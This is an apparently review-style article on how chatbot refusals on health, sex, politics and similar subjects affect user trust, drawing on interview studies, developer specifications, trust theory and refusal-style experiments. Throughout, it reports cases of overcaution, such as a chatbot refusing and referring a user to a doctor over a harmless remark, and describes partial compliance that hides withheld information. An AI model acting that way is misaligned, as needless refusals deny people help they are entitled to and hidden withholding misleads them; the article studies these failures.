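# User Expectations, Chatbot Refusals and Trust on Sensitive Subjects

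## What users ask of chatbots on sensitive subjects, and how refusals arise

People ask chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude about symptoms, sex, bereavement, elections, legal trouble and suicide. A careless answer on such subjects can do harm, and users often have to disclose something private to ask. Developers therefore train chatbots to withhold some answers. A refusal here means any reply in which the chatbot does not do what the user asked, whether or not it says so. Developers defend refusals as protection, but some users feel rebuffed, and researchers have begun to ask whether this makes them trust the chatbot less.

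Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) interviewed people who use chatbots for mental health support in *Beyond the Single Turn*. One man, identified as U5, was talking with a chatbot about getting older. He said that he could have a couple of drinks without feeling tired when he was young, but now a single one wore him out. He recalled the chatbot replying, "I'm not able to give medical advice. You should speak to a doctor".

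U5's remark contained no question, and a friend would simply have talked with him about it. He expected the chatbot not to judge him. He found it easier to be honest with a chatbot than with a human professional because he did not have to wonder what somebody else would think of him. The reply was an expectation violation, which is conduct that departs, for better or worse, from what a person expected of the other party. U5 thought the reply was worse than he had expected. The chatbot no longer seemed to be on his side, and he became unsure what would happen to the things he had told it. He found the advice to see a doctor infantilizing because he already knew he could call one.

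Rules about health are meant to stop a system that has no licence and cannot examine anyone from giving a confident diagnosis or treatment, which U5 had not requested. In the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) says the model should give people information on medical, legal and financial matters, add a short disclaimer and leave definitive advice to licensed professionals. In one example, a user gets dizzy on standing up. The approved answer explains that a sudden drop in blood pressure typically causes this, lists common reasons for the drop, suggests standing up slowly and describes when to see a doctor. OpenAI marks the flat diagnosis "You have orthostatic hypotension" as a violation. In another example, a user asks about buying shares, and OpenAI also marks as a violation a reply in which the model only states that it is not a licensed adviser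 and mentions a few general considerations.

OpenAI's rule may not have applied to the chatbot U5 was using. Under such a rule, though, the reply he got would have been a mistake even if he had asked a medical question. When rumours spread in 2025 that ChatGPT could no longer give medical or legal advice, OpenAI's head of medical AI, Karan Singhal, denied them. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT’s behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same*, he said the chatbot had never been a substitute for expert advice but could still help people understand medical and legal topics.

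In politics, too, what people request differs from what developers worry about. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week. About 5.75% of US conversations on the consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Users asked Claude whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01%. They more often wanted information to help them make up their own minds, such as where a candidate stood on an issue.

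### Kinds of refusal, and replies that resemble them

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, sorts replies by whether the chatbot's reason is ethical or technical, and by whether it declines the task or attempts it with a warning. The table builds on that scheme, and most of its examples come from Pasch or from the sample replies in OpenAI's Model Spec.

| Term | Meaning | Example | Source of example |
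|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical refusal | A refusal on grounds of safety, law, morality or appropriateness | A user asks how to hack a computer and gets only an apology | Pasch |
| Technical refusal | A refusal because the system lacks the ability, the data or the knowledge | A user asks for the current gold price and learns that the chatbot has no live data | Pasch |
| Over-refusal | Refusing a request that is harmless or that the system's own rules allow | A user asks what happens in the body during intercourse, and the chatbot declines to write erotica | OpenAI |
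| Disclaimer | A stated limit or warning attached to a reply that still attempts the task | The chatbot states that it does not encourage gambling, then supplies the betting formula | Pasch |
| Referral | Advice to contact a person or service outside the conversation | A user who mentions suicide gets the number of a crisis line | OpenAI |
| Partial compliance | A general answer that leaves out usable detail and does not say that anything was withheld | A user asks how to come off sleeping pills and reads only that it is best to go slowly | Invented |
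| Safe completion | A reply that helps as far as safety rules allow | A user asks for a sex scene, and the chatbot declines the explicit part and writes a milder story | OpenAI |
| Dismissive reply | A reply that stays on the subject but brushes the person's concern aside, without openly refusing | A user who mentions suicide reads that it is important to be positive | OpenAI |

The categories overlap. The two-sentence reply to U5 combined an ethical refusal with a referral, and it was also an over-refusal because his remark was harmless. Its wording made the ethical refusal sound technical. "I'm not able to" suggests a missing capability, but language models can discuss alcohol and ageing at length, and the obstacle was almost certainly a restriction on medical topics. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides refusals more finely, by where they place responsibility.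 A chatbot can say it is unable to help, cite its developer's policy, or present the request itself as wrong.

A chatbot can refuse a request without saying so. Li and colleagues describe models that silently reinterpret a request as a more innocent one and answer that instead. They therefore classify a reply by what it provides, whether or not it states a refusal, since a model may state a refusal and then answer, or agree to answer and then not do so.

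Whether a referral counts as help depends on the rest of the reply and on the risk. In one of OpenAI's samples, a user on a video call points to a chainsaw and asks how to use it. The approved reply assumes the user is a beginner and recommends professional guidance. In another sample, a user shows how they chop vegetables and asks whether the technique is right. OpenAI rejects the same sentence about professional guidance in this case, with the note "Refuses to be helpful", and prefers a reply that points out the loose grip.

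### How a refusal comes about

Chatbot refusals stem from written rules meant to prevent harm. Some harms affect the user, and OpenAI names incorrect medication doses and instructions for self-harm as examples. Others affect third parties, as when a chatbot helps someone plan an act of violence, produces hateful material or exposes private information. Developers also want to protect themselves, and one of OpenAI's stated goals is to shield the company from legal and reputational harm. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out Anthropic's principles for its models, likewise acknowledges that the company's more specific guidelines, including any on medical advice, may reflect commercial, legal or reputational considerations. A user told to "speak to a doctor" cannot tell whether the advice serves their interests or the company's.

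Both companies also treat excessive caution as a failure. Askell and colleagues write that unhelpfulness is never "trivially 'safe'". OpenAI's sample violations include refusals of harmless requests, such as a request to translate into German a question about whether cannabis is legal.

Because instructions can conflict, OpenAI ranks them. Its own fixed rules come first, then its adjustable instructions, those of developers who build services on its models, those of users, and finally defaults that context alone can override. The rule on medical and legal advice sits at the developer level, so a company building a tool for physicians could switch it off, but a patient using the tool could not. Nobody outside OpenAI can override the rule against encouraging self-harm. OpenAI regrouped its rules around five values in October 2026 with *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*,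 but Mowshowitz (2026) compared the editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged.

Much of the influence these rules have on a chatbot comes through training. In a standard method, raters, who may be people or other AI models working from written principles, see two replies to the same message and pick the better one. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to score replies in a way that predicts those picks. If d is the score of reply A minus the score of reply B, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a two-point lead for A gives about 88%. The developer then adjusts the chatbot, over many rounds, to produce high-scoring replies more often. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reported that Anthropic uses its constitution both to generate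 training examples and to rank responses.

This process produces a general tendency, which can affect replies it was not meant for. If raters favour a referral whenever health comes up, the chatbot may learn to produce one whenever drink, age and tiredness appear in the same message. That would explain the reply to U5, though nobody has traced it. Askell and colleagues worry, more broadly, that a model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this does the person no good, might come to regard itself as something that "cares more about covering myself than meeting the needs of the person". They present this as their current understanding of how training generalises. Their concern is also a reason to distrust a rule that looks harmless in any single conversation.

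Developers still often want chatbots to refer users to outside support. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an October 2025 update to ChatGPT, for which the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts to help the chatbot recognise distress more reliably, respond with care and guide people towards real-world support. However, training does not reproduce the written rules exactly, and OpenAI concedes that its deployed models do not yet fully reflect its Model Spec.

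Some refusals come from a separate filter, a program that a company can run to check messages for forbidden content and block them before the chatbot answers or before the user sees the answer. OpenAI's Moderation API, which Pasch used to classify messages, flags violence, self-harm, hate, sexual content and illegal activity. The company running the service decides what happens after a flag. When Li and colleagues sent harmful requests to a range of models, safety filters blocked a few of the requests and returned an error message. They call this a maximally bare refusal, because there is no reply in which to apologise, explain or suggest anything else. OpenAI treats blocking requests as outside the scope of the Model Spec, partly because the model often lacks the context to judge misuse itself.

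The company that deploys a chatbot, which OpenAI calls a developer and Anthropic calls an operator, may add its own instructions. A shop, bank or clinic can place text ahead of every conversation to set the chatbot's task and limits, and users usually do not see it. OpenAI gives these companies wide latitude, reasoning that those that restrict their users too much will lose them to competitors, but it does set limits on concealment. In one of its examples, a company has told the model to use only metric units, and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. The model should say that it cannot answer in miles and then give the distance in kilometres. A bare refusal is a violation, and so is giving kilometres without comment, because the user would not learn that a restriction had shaped the answer. But if the company has marked its instructions as confidential, the user may never find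 out why the chatbot held back.

These routes look alike to users. U5 could not have known whether the two sentences he received came from a written rule, a tendency left over from training or an instruction from the company running the service, and he judged the chatbot by the sentences themselves.

### Trust, satisfaction, preference and trustworthiness

That reply might have changed U5's satisfaction, preference or trust. Satisfaction is how content a person is with an answer or a conversation. Preference is the choice of one reply over another. Trust is a belief about the chatbot that a person is prepared to act on, and it has at least two parts. Performance trust is the belief that the chatbot is competent and reliable. Moral trust is the belief that it is honest, fair and well disposed towards the user. U5's complaint that the chatbot was no longer on his side concerns moral trust,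 and he could have made it while still believing every medical fact the chatbot gave him.

Researchers often measure preference, satisfaction or trust and then draw conclusions about another of the three. Pasch, for example, measures satisfaction by which of two replies a user picks. This is reasonable, but a user who picks the better of two poor replies may be satisfied with neither, and a choice made after a single exchange reveals little about whether that user would confide in the chatbot a week later. Users can also be dissatisfied with a reply without losing trust in the chatbot. Pasch presents the argument that an ethical refusal can strengthen trust because some users see it as a sign of responsibility, whereas a technical refusal may suggest incompetence.

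A system is trustworthy if it deserves trust, and surveying users cannot establish whether it does. Suppose the chatbot had warmly told U5 that tiredness after one drink was nothing to worry about. He would probably have preferred that reply, felt better and kept confiding in the chatbot. But if the tiredness had been an early sign of illness, a chatbot that reassured him would have deserved less trust than the one that annoyed him.

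Developers and researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule, to test some aspects of trustworthiness and compare models. According to Tang and colleagues, refusal benchmarks usually present single messages and score whether the model correctly refuses. An item made from U5's remark would consist of a sentence or two about alcohol and a label marking them as harmless, and the reply he received would count as an error. A benchmark such as SORRY-Bench would not include his remark because, as Pasch notes, it contains only scripted high-risk questions. A chatbot could get a perfect score on those questions and still tell every user who mentions drinking to see a doctor.

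## Theories and questionnaires on whether conduct counts apart from competence

A chatbot that tells everyone who mentions drinking to see a doctor may still be competent in medicine. Its effect on people's trust depends on whether they judge how it treats them separately from its competence. The claim that good performance cannot restore trust lost through bad conduct rests mainly on three theories, all older than today's chatbots.

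### Trust, expectations and social rules

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) sets out to explain why people at work trust one another. It defines trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party", in the expectation that the other party will do something important to the trusting person, whether or not that person can check. This willingness depends partly on how readily a person trusts anyone, and partly on three judgements about the other party. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so people may trust a colleague with analysis but not with an important customer. Benevolence is wanting to do the trusting person good, aside from any profit motive. Integrity is keeping to principles the trusting person finds acceptable. Ability corresponds roughly to performance trust, and benevolence and integrity to moral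 trust.

Ability, benevolence and integrity can vary independently. Mayer and colleagues imagine an employee who needs a mentor, and a possible mentor who is outstandingly skilled and known for honesty but has no particular attachment to the employee. They doubt that the employee would tell this person about mistakes, because the mentor might use the information to help the company at the employee's expense. U5 had a similar worry after the chatbot referred him to a doctor.

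Mayer and colleagues argue that a perceived lack of ability, integrity or benevolence can undermine trust, but that some trust can survive a weakness. They describe trust as a function of these three judgements without specifying the function. Suppose a user gives a chatbot 9 out of 10 for ability, 6 for integrity and 3 for benevolence. If trust is the average, it is 6, and a gain in ability can make up for an equal loss of benevolence. If trust equals the lowest score, it is 3, and no improvement in ability will raise it. People who say that performance cannot restore trust are assuming something like the lowest-score rule, which is not part of the original model.

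Field evidence suggests that conduct affects trust at work. In *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, Mayer and Davis (1999) followed employees for 14 months and found that a more acceptable appraisal system increased their trust in top management. It did so by improving employees' judgements of management's ability, benevolence and integrity. A fairer procedure apparently led employees to see their managers as more capable too, so people may separate conduct from competence less than the definitions do.

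Mayer and colleagues also distinguish trust from cooperation and predictability. People cooperate with those they distrust when they have no alternative, and a user may keep returning to a chatbot for the same reason. A boss who always punishes anyone who brings bad news is predictable, and employees learn to keep bad news to themselves. A chatbot that answered every mention of alcohol with a referral would also be predictable, and its users might learn not to mention alcohol.

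The model also predicts that integrity counts most early in a relationship, when people know little about whether the other party cares about them, and that benevolence gains weight as the relationship develops. If that holds for chatbots, a cold refusal should reduce trust more among people who have confided in one for months than among volunteers using one for the first time.

The communication researcher Judee Burgoon developed expectancy violations theory to explain how people react when others behave unexpectedly. EBSCO's *Expectancy Violations Theory* quotes her 1993 definition of expectations as "an enduring pattern of anticipated behavior". People largely overlook conduct that fits the pattern, but they notice conduct that breaks it and judge it as good or bad. The textbook outline by A First Look adds that an expectation is what a person predicts, which can differ from what the person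 wants. Someone whose chatbot has refused ten questions about sex will predict an eleventh refusal, so that refusal violates no expectation, though it may be just as unwelcome as the others.

An experiment on conversations between people, *Effects of communication expectancies* (1993), compared a pleasant, involved style of communication with an unpleasant, uninvolved one. People expected the unpleasant style less and rated those who used it as less credible and less attractive. Results with computers are more mixed. In *Application of Expectancy Violations Theory* (2016), Burgoon, Bonito and colleagues had people make decisions with the help of embodied agents (computer characters with a face or body). Agents that surprised people pleasantly did better on some measures than either human partners or other agents. But agents that disappointed people did no worse than agents that met low expectations.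 This suggests that a bad reply may do the same harm whether or not the user expected it.

Both theories describe relations between people, and Mayer and colleagues even limit their definition to parties that the trusting person perceives as acting with volition. The case for applying the theories to machines comes largely from *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000), a review of experiments in which people followed social rules such as politeness and reciprocity when dealing with computers. Nass and Moon believe that people apply such rules out of habit, without reflection, and not because they think of the computers as human. *How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) describes an experiment in which users gave more help to a computer that had helped them earlier than to a different computer. It also reports evidence of retaliation. If people treat chatbots the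 same way, an unhelpful reply could provoke something closer to resentment than to irritation at a broken tool.

The result of the best-known of these experiments did not replicate. In 1994 a computer taught students some facts, tested them and then praised its own teaching. Students who rated it on the same machine gave it an average of 5.6 out of 10, while those who used an identical machine next door gave it 4.5, as though the first group were being polite to the computer. Each group had only ten students. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 people, and both groups gave an average of 5.7. Heyselaar concludes that people may treat only new technology socially, but concedes that participants today might assume the two machines share data and so might have been polite to both.

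*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that the effect should still apply to chatbots, because they are new and give off more social cues than a desktop computer. That is a reasonable guess, since the computer in the original experiment never called itself "I", but if Heyselaar is right, the effect will fade as chatbots become ordinary. Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, reporting that users tend to treat a chatbot's output as deliberate and reasoned. Users who see a refusal as deliberate may look for a motive behind it.

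### Two predictions about refusals

Pasch draws two opposite predictions from this background. One is that ethical refusals put users off more than technical ones. A user who is told that a chatbot has no live gold price learns about a limit of the machine, while a user who is told that a request is inappropriate learns that the chatbot has judged their motives and disapproves. People rarely expect such judgment from something they have asked for help, and they may also feel watched if the chatbot gives no reason. In the terms of Mayer and colleagues, the technical refusal lowers perceived ability, and the ethical refusal lowers perceived benevolence.

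The rival prediction is that ethical refusals put users off less than technical ones, because users may see an ethical refusal as a responsible safeguard, while a technical one suggests incompetence. Both predictions are about satisfaction, although much of the reasoning behind them is about trust.

Integrity, by definition, requires principles that the trusting person accepts, so the effect of a refusal may depend on whether the user accepts the rule behind it. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to get into an email account without the password, a user who was merely curious may approve of the rule and trust the chatbot more, while a user locked out of their own account will probably feel accused. Each prediction could therefore be right for some users and some requests. U5's case fits the prediction that refusals lower trust, because no rule he would have accepted required the chatbot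 to stop talking about getting older.

Pasch also suggests that plainly stating a technical limit might raise trust in health and law by signalling caution. Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues tested a similar idea in *AI talking science*, with 508 people and a chatbot that gave information about nanoparticles in sunscreen. A disclaimer about the chatbot's uncertain training data did not significantly change how trustworthy people found the chatbot. But the chatbot still answered, so the result may not apply to refusals.

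An ethical refusal can reassure people only if they want the safeguard behind it. Pasch says that users generally support safeguards against harmful content, citing work by Kieslich and colleagues from 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. This general support does not show which requests people think a chatbot should refuse. People who favour a rule against dangerous medical advice may still object when it blocks their own question.

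*Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (Gaba, Wall and colleagues, 2025) gives more specific evidence from interviews with 25 people, who came mostly through university networks and do not represent the public. Seventeen were reluctant to recommend ChatGPT to help a doctor who was unsure of a diagnosis. They considered it suitable for general information but not for critical decisions. Some would let it make a first assessment of symptoms, and one was happy to ask it about a headache or a cold. People with these views would probably accept a chatbot's refusal to diagnose them, but they would have less reason to accept a refusal to discuss tiredness at all.

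### What the ratings show

Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, 77 of them in computer science. The students rated their overall trust in ChatGPT and seven of its qualities on five-point scales. The quality closest to moral trust, which the study calls risk, concerned ethical compliance, and a higher score meant a more favourable view.

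The table shows how each quality related to overall trust. The correlation measures this relationship for each quality by itself. The weight comes from a regression, which estimates how much trust differs with each quality when the other six stay equal. A p-value below 0.05 is usually considered statistically significant.

| Quality | Correlation with overall trust | Weight in the regression | p-value of the weight |
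|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 0.55 | 0.34 | below 0.001 |
| Risk (ethical compliance) | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.017 |
| Transparency | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.123 |
| Ease of use | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.311 |
| Predictability | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.755 |
| Human-likeness | 0.14 | −0.01 | 0.933 |
| Reputation | 0.23 | −0.01 | 0.954 |

Together, the seven qualities explained 43.9% of the variance in overall trust among students. Only expertise and ethical compliance had significant weights. So among students who thought ChatGPT equally expert, those who thought it more ethical tended to trust it more, which gives some support to the idea that conduct counts apart from competence. Bouyzourn and Birch also credit transparency and ease of use with secondary effects, but the regression does not establish them.

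The same figures do not support the stronger claim that competence cannot compensate for conduct. If the weights are points of trust per point of rating, a one-point drop in ethical compliance goes with 0.19 less trust, which a gain of about 0.56 points in expertise would offset. But this type of regression assumes that compensation is possible, because it adds the qualities together. To show that expertise stops helping when ethical compliance falls too low, the analysis would have to allow for such a threshold.

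Human-likeness hardly mattered, and some students disliked it. Ella, one of four students the researchers interviewed, said that a chatbot's attempts to seem human made her feel tricked. This is consistent with Nass and Moon's view that people can judge a computer socially without seeing it as human. However, the students mostly used ChatGPT for work such as coding and summarising, and they might weigh ethics and expertise differently when asking about an illness or a death.

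Gaba and colleagues measured moral and performance trust directly. They interviewed nine non-binary or transgender people, eight women and eight men. Each person rated both kinds of trust before and after spending about an hour discussing bias and reading stories ChatGPT had written about a man, a woman, a non-binary person or simply a person.

Participants overall rated ChatGPT higher on performance than on morality, and men gave the highest ratings on both. Non-binary and transgender participants rated its performance significantly higher than women did, but rated its morality about as low as women did. They could evidently think the system competent without thinking it well disposed. Several found the stories condescending or stereotyped, and one called the writing about non-binary people "depersonalizing". Another recalled that ChatGPT's tone changed once it recognised the user's identity,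 and that it refused to answer some questions about gender.

This is the clearest sign in the questionnaires that the two kinds of trust can diverge, but it depends on nine people. Ratings also fell over the course of the interview, and Gaba and colleagues warn that participants may have given the answers they thought the interviewer wanted. The stories came from the free version of ChatGPT 3.5 available in February 2024, and newer models may write differently about gender.

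Tolsdorf and colleagues, by contrast, found that people thought a chatbot more trustworthy after looking for faults in its answers. They asked 254 people in the United States to investigate whether the chatbot gave problematic, questionable or unfair answers. The participants held 551 conversations on subjects they chose and flagged whatever troubled them. Their trust rose whether or not they had found a problem. If bad conduct did damage that competence could not repair, those who found a problem should have come away trusting the chatbot less.

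Expectancy violations theory offers one explanation. Participants often failed to find the faults they had expected, so the chatbot may have pleasantly surprised them even when they caught an error. The University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, an account of the same research, describes people treating their trick questions as an audit that the chatbot had passed. A professional tone, quick replies and the presence of citations also impressed them. Some tested the chatbot by asking for instructions for illegal acts, and a person running that test would count a refusal as the right answer. The setting therefore made participants more likely to see refusing as responsible.

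The participants were also inspecting the chatbot and had little to lose if it behaved badly, and Mayer and colleagues regard having something to lose as essential to trust. U5 was vulnerable in a way that someone asking a trick question is not, because he had disclosed something about himself before the chatbot rebuffed him. Simply using a chatbot may also raise trust ratings. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), 60 people who had not been looking for faults rated their trust in AI in general at 3.57 on average before using a chatbot, and their trust in that chatbot at 3.85 afterwards. The comparison is imperfect, because people may trust a product they have just used more than a whole technology, but it suggests that some of the rise among the 254 was unrelated to what their probing uncovered.

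### Why the two kinds of trust are hard to separate

People who rate a chatbot highly on one virtue tend to rate it highly on the others. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) measures trust with four statements, which say that AI chatbots are reliable, are dependable, have integrity and can be trusted. The scale's Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely answers to the statements agree, is 0.93. Alpha is roughly kr / (1 + (k − 1)r) for k statements with an average correlation of r, so the average correlation between these four is about 0.77. Researchers usually want a high alpha because it means the statements measure something in common. Here it also means that respondents barely distinguished between a chatbot's reliability and its integrity.

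One possible reason is the halo effect, in which a single good quality colours a person's view of all the others. Gulati and Oliver (2026) describe users who assume that a chatbot is competent, accurate or trustworthy because it is fluent or polite. The reverse could also happen, and a user who resents a refusal might rate the chatbot's knowledge lower without having seen it tested. If ratings of conduct and competence both fall after a refusal, researchers cannot tell whether the user judged the two separately. Because halo effects push ratings together, the divergence that Gaba and colleagues found is harder to dismiss, although their sample was small.

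Correlated ratings also make the Edinburgh figures harder to interpret. When ratings of two qualities rise and fall together, a regression has little information for separating their contributions, and its weights can shift from one sample to the next. Transparency was as closely correlated with trust as ethical compliance was, yet only ethical compliance kept a significant weight. With a different 115 students, transparency might have kept one instead. A single survey also cannot show whether students trust ChatGPT because they think it ethical or think it ethical because they already like and trust it.

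Researchers disagree about which kind of trust some qualities belong to. Gaba and colleagues count reliability as part of performance, whereas Mayer and colleagues treat unreliability as damage to integrity. If a chatbot answers a question about abortion one day and refuses it the next, the inconsistency might therefore count as a loss of performance trust in one study and a loss of moral trust in another.

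Trust questionnaires can also pass validation without anyone checking whether they detect bad conduct. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) tested trust questionnaires by showing people videos of trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. The untrustworthy chatbot answered easy questions wrongly, saying for instance that 50 is bigger than 5,000. A questionnaire that detects this difference is sensitive to factual errors, but it might not detect contempt in a chatbot that answers accurately.

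More specific questions help. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) has separate items on whether the chatbot provides credible information, whether it respects the user's perspective and whether the user feels safe sharing emotions with it. U5 could have agreed with the first and rejected the other two. Behavior is another source of evidence. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* records whether people check a chatbot's sources and treats checking as a sign of lower trust. This measure comes closer to the idea of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, but it would reveal little about moral trust, since a user can accept a chatbot's facts unchecked and still decide never to tell it anything private.

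To separate the two kinds of trust, researchers have to vary a chatbot's conduct, keep its information the same, and score each kind of trust separately. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), an experiment on chatbots that side with the user too readily, used a questionnaire with separate moral and performance scores from 0 to 7. Researchers could use the same questionnaire to compare two refusals that withhold the same information, one courteous and the other accusing.

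## Experiments that vary how a chatbot refuses and how often

Experiments can show more directly than questionnaires how refusals affect people, because the researchers decide who gets refused, in what words and how often. So far, these experiments have mostly measured reactions to a reply, such as satisfaction and frustration, rather than trust.

Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024), in *As an AI language model, I cannot*, compared four ways for a language model to refuse a request. One of their two studies covered requests beyond the model's technical abilities, and the other covered requests that a social policy stopped it from fulfilling. The baseline was a brief denial with no reason. As the names of the other three suggest, a factual denial states the facts behind the refusal, a diverting one steers the user towards something else, and an opinionated one expresses a view. If a user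 asked whether to leave a job, a brief denial might be "I can't help with that", while a diverting one might offer to list things people often consider before they resign.

Participants found the brief denial significantly more frustrating, and significantly less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally appreciated the diverting style. The reply to U5 was similar to the brief style and added only a referral.

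A diverting denial may seem more considerate than a brief one, but it also gives the user something to read or do. Either difference could explain its higher ratings for usefulness and relevance. Comparing styles within each study also doesn't show whether people mind ethical refusals more than technical ones, so both of Pasch's predictions remain possible.

### One request answered in five ways

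Zheng, Hu and colleagues adapted three of these styles in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) and added two in which the chatbot gives the user some or all of the information. In one request from their experiment, the user asks for the best way to recover deleted messages from a phone. The table gives a reply to that request for each of the five strategies, invented to fit the strategy's definition.

| Strategy | What the chatbot does | Sample reply |
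|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | Declines without elaborating | "I can't help with that." |
| Explanation-based refusal | Declines and gives a reason | "I can't help with that, because the messages may be private and belong to someone else." |
| Redirection | Declines, then offers something related | "I can't go into recovering messages, but I can explain how to back up a phone." |
| Partial compliance | Seems cooperative but stays vague, and does not mention holding anything back | "It is sometimes possible to get messages back. It depends on the phone, its settings and how much time has passed." |
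| Full compliance | Gives complete and specific information | "Look in the recently deleted folder. If the messages have gone from there, restore a backup made before the deletion." |

Zheng and colleagues count every strategy except full compliance as a refusal.

Each request came with a motive for the participant to adopt. In the benign version of the phone request, the participant was helping a relative recover treasured photos and messages. In the malicious version, the participant wanted to expose someone else's private conversations. Both versions used the same wording, and the researchers based the chatbot's replies on the request alone, not the motive.

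The researchers had the language model GPT-4o draft requests with paired motives, then asked six people to label each pairing as benign, malicious or ambiguous. They kept a request only if at least five of the six agreed on the intended label. Only 45 of the 280 requests met this standard, and the experiment used 20 of them. Participants might ask how vaccines work, either to complete a medical assignment or to write a speech against vaccination, or how to gather someone's family history, either as a genealogist with a client or as a blackmailer.

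Each of the 480 participants used four chatbots, which covered dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. They sent each chatbot one request with a benign motive and one with a malicious motive. In one group, the chatbots fulfilled the benign requests and refused the malicious ones, and in the other group they did the reverse. Each participant therefore received four full answers and four refusals, one of each kind, for a total of 3,840 replies across the study. The researchers rotated the refusals so that each kind appeared equally often with each type of topic.

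Participants answered ten questions on seven-point scales immediately after each reply. None mentioned trust. The question closest to moral trust was how ethically appropriate the reply was, and the one closest to performance trust was how helpful it was. Participants also rated how likely they would be to continue using the chatbot.

### How much of the harm partial compliance avoided

The averages below follow from the regression that Zheng and colleagues report. Higher numbers are better except in the last column.

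| Strategy | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness | Transparency | Would keep using it | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.38 | 5.52 | 5.96 | 5.35 | 5.49 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | 3.96 | 4.11 | 5.34 | 4.41 | 4.28 | 3.41 |
| Explanation-based refusal | 2.30 | 2.84 | 4.51 | 4.25 | 3.30 | 4.61 |
| Redirection | 2.59 | 2.78 | 4.25 | 3.58 | 3.24 | 4.57 |
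| Direct refusal | 1.70 | 2.07 | 3.60 | 2.72 | 2.51 | 5.15 |

Compared with a full answer, a direct refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.45 points, while partial compliance lowered it by 1.41, or 59% less. On the other ratings, including how disturbed participants felt, the negative effect of partial compliance was 59% to 84% smaller than that of a direct refusal. Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance as the best way to refuse, but found that language models seldom use it and that reward models often score it low. These ratings cannot show whether a chatbot should hold back information without saying so.

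Redirection did no better than an explained refusal on most ratings, and did worse on ethical appropriateness and transparency. It also fared worse than the diverting style did in the studies by Wester and colleagues. One possible reason is that people who had just received full answers to other requests were disappointed to be offered a substitute topic. The substitutes may also have differed in quality, since a useful alternative and an irrelevant one both count as redirection.

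Partial compliance gives the user some information about the subject, an advantage that has little to do with politeness. Participants also rated how far the chatbot had complied with their request, and they placed partial compliance only 1.34 points below full compliance and a direct refusal 4.18 points below. They generally preferred the replies that they thought had complied more. So the experiment does not show that a vague reply is a better way than a direct refusal to withhold the same information.

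A direct refusal and an explanation-based refusal make a fairer comparison, since both withhold everything the user asked for. A direct refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.45 points, and an explanation recovered 0.77 of them, or about a fifth. The explanation also recovered nearly three fifths of the loss in transparency and about two fifths of the loss in ethical appropriateness, but only a sixth of the loss in helpfulness. This is what one would expect if people judge a chatbot's conduct partly separately from its competence.

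The transparency ratings are harder to rely on because participants rated only how transparent the reply seemed about what the chatbot had decided to disclose. Partial compliance, which by definition hides the fact that something is missing, scored 4.41, slightly above the 4.25 for a refusal that openly gave its reason. Participants had no full answer for comparison, so they could not see what the vague reply left out. A chatbot can evidently get a good transparency rating by hiding a refusal well, which is one way users can come to trust a chatbot more than they should.

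### What motive changed

Zheng and colleagues found that people judged the ethics of a reply mainly by what the chatbot did, and much less by why the user had asked. They report this using eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings associated with a given factor.

Eta squared is the share of the variation in ratings that the type of reply accounts for. Suppose two people rate a direct refusal 2 and 4, and two others rate a full answer 6 and 8. The overall average is 5, and the squared distances of the four ratings from it are 9, 1, 1 and 9, which add up to 20. Replacing each rating with its group's average, 3 for the refusal and 7 for the full answer, makes each squared distance 4, for a total of 16. Eta squared is 16 divided by 20, which is 0.8, or 80%. If the two groups had the same average, it would be 0.

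The response strategy accounted for about 22% of the variation in ethical appropriateness (eta squared = 0.219), and the motive accounted for 0.04% (eta squared = 0.0004). Part of this difference comes from the design, because the five strategies ranged from a complete answer to a one-sentence refusal, whereas the motive was a short description that participants read and had to keep in mind. A more vivid motive or a narrower range of replies would have reduced the difference.

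The figure for motive is also only an average across all replies. A malicious motive could make people more accepting of refusals and less accepting of full answers, and the two effects would cancel out in that average. The regression results allow a separate average for each motive.

| Strategy | Satisfaction, benign motive | Satisfaction, malicious motive | Ethical appropriateness, benign motive | Ethical appropriateness, malicious motive |
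|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.7 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 4.1 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Explanation-based refusal | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Redirection | 2.7 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Direct refusal | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 4.1 |

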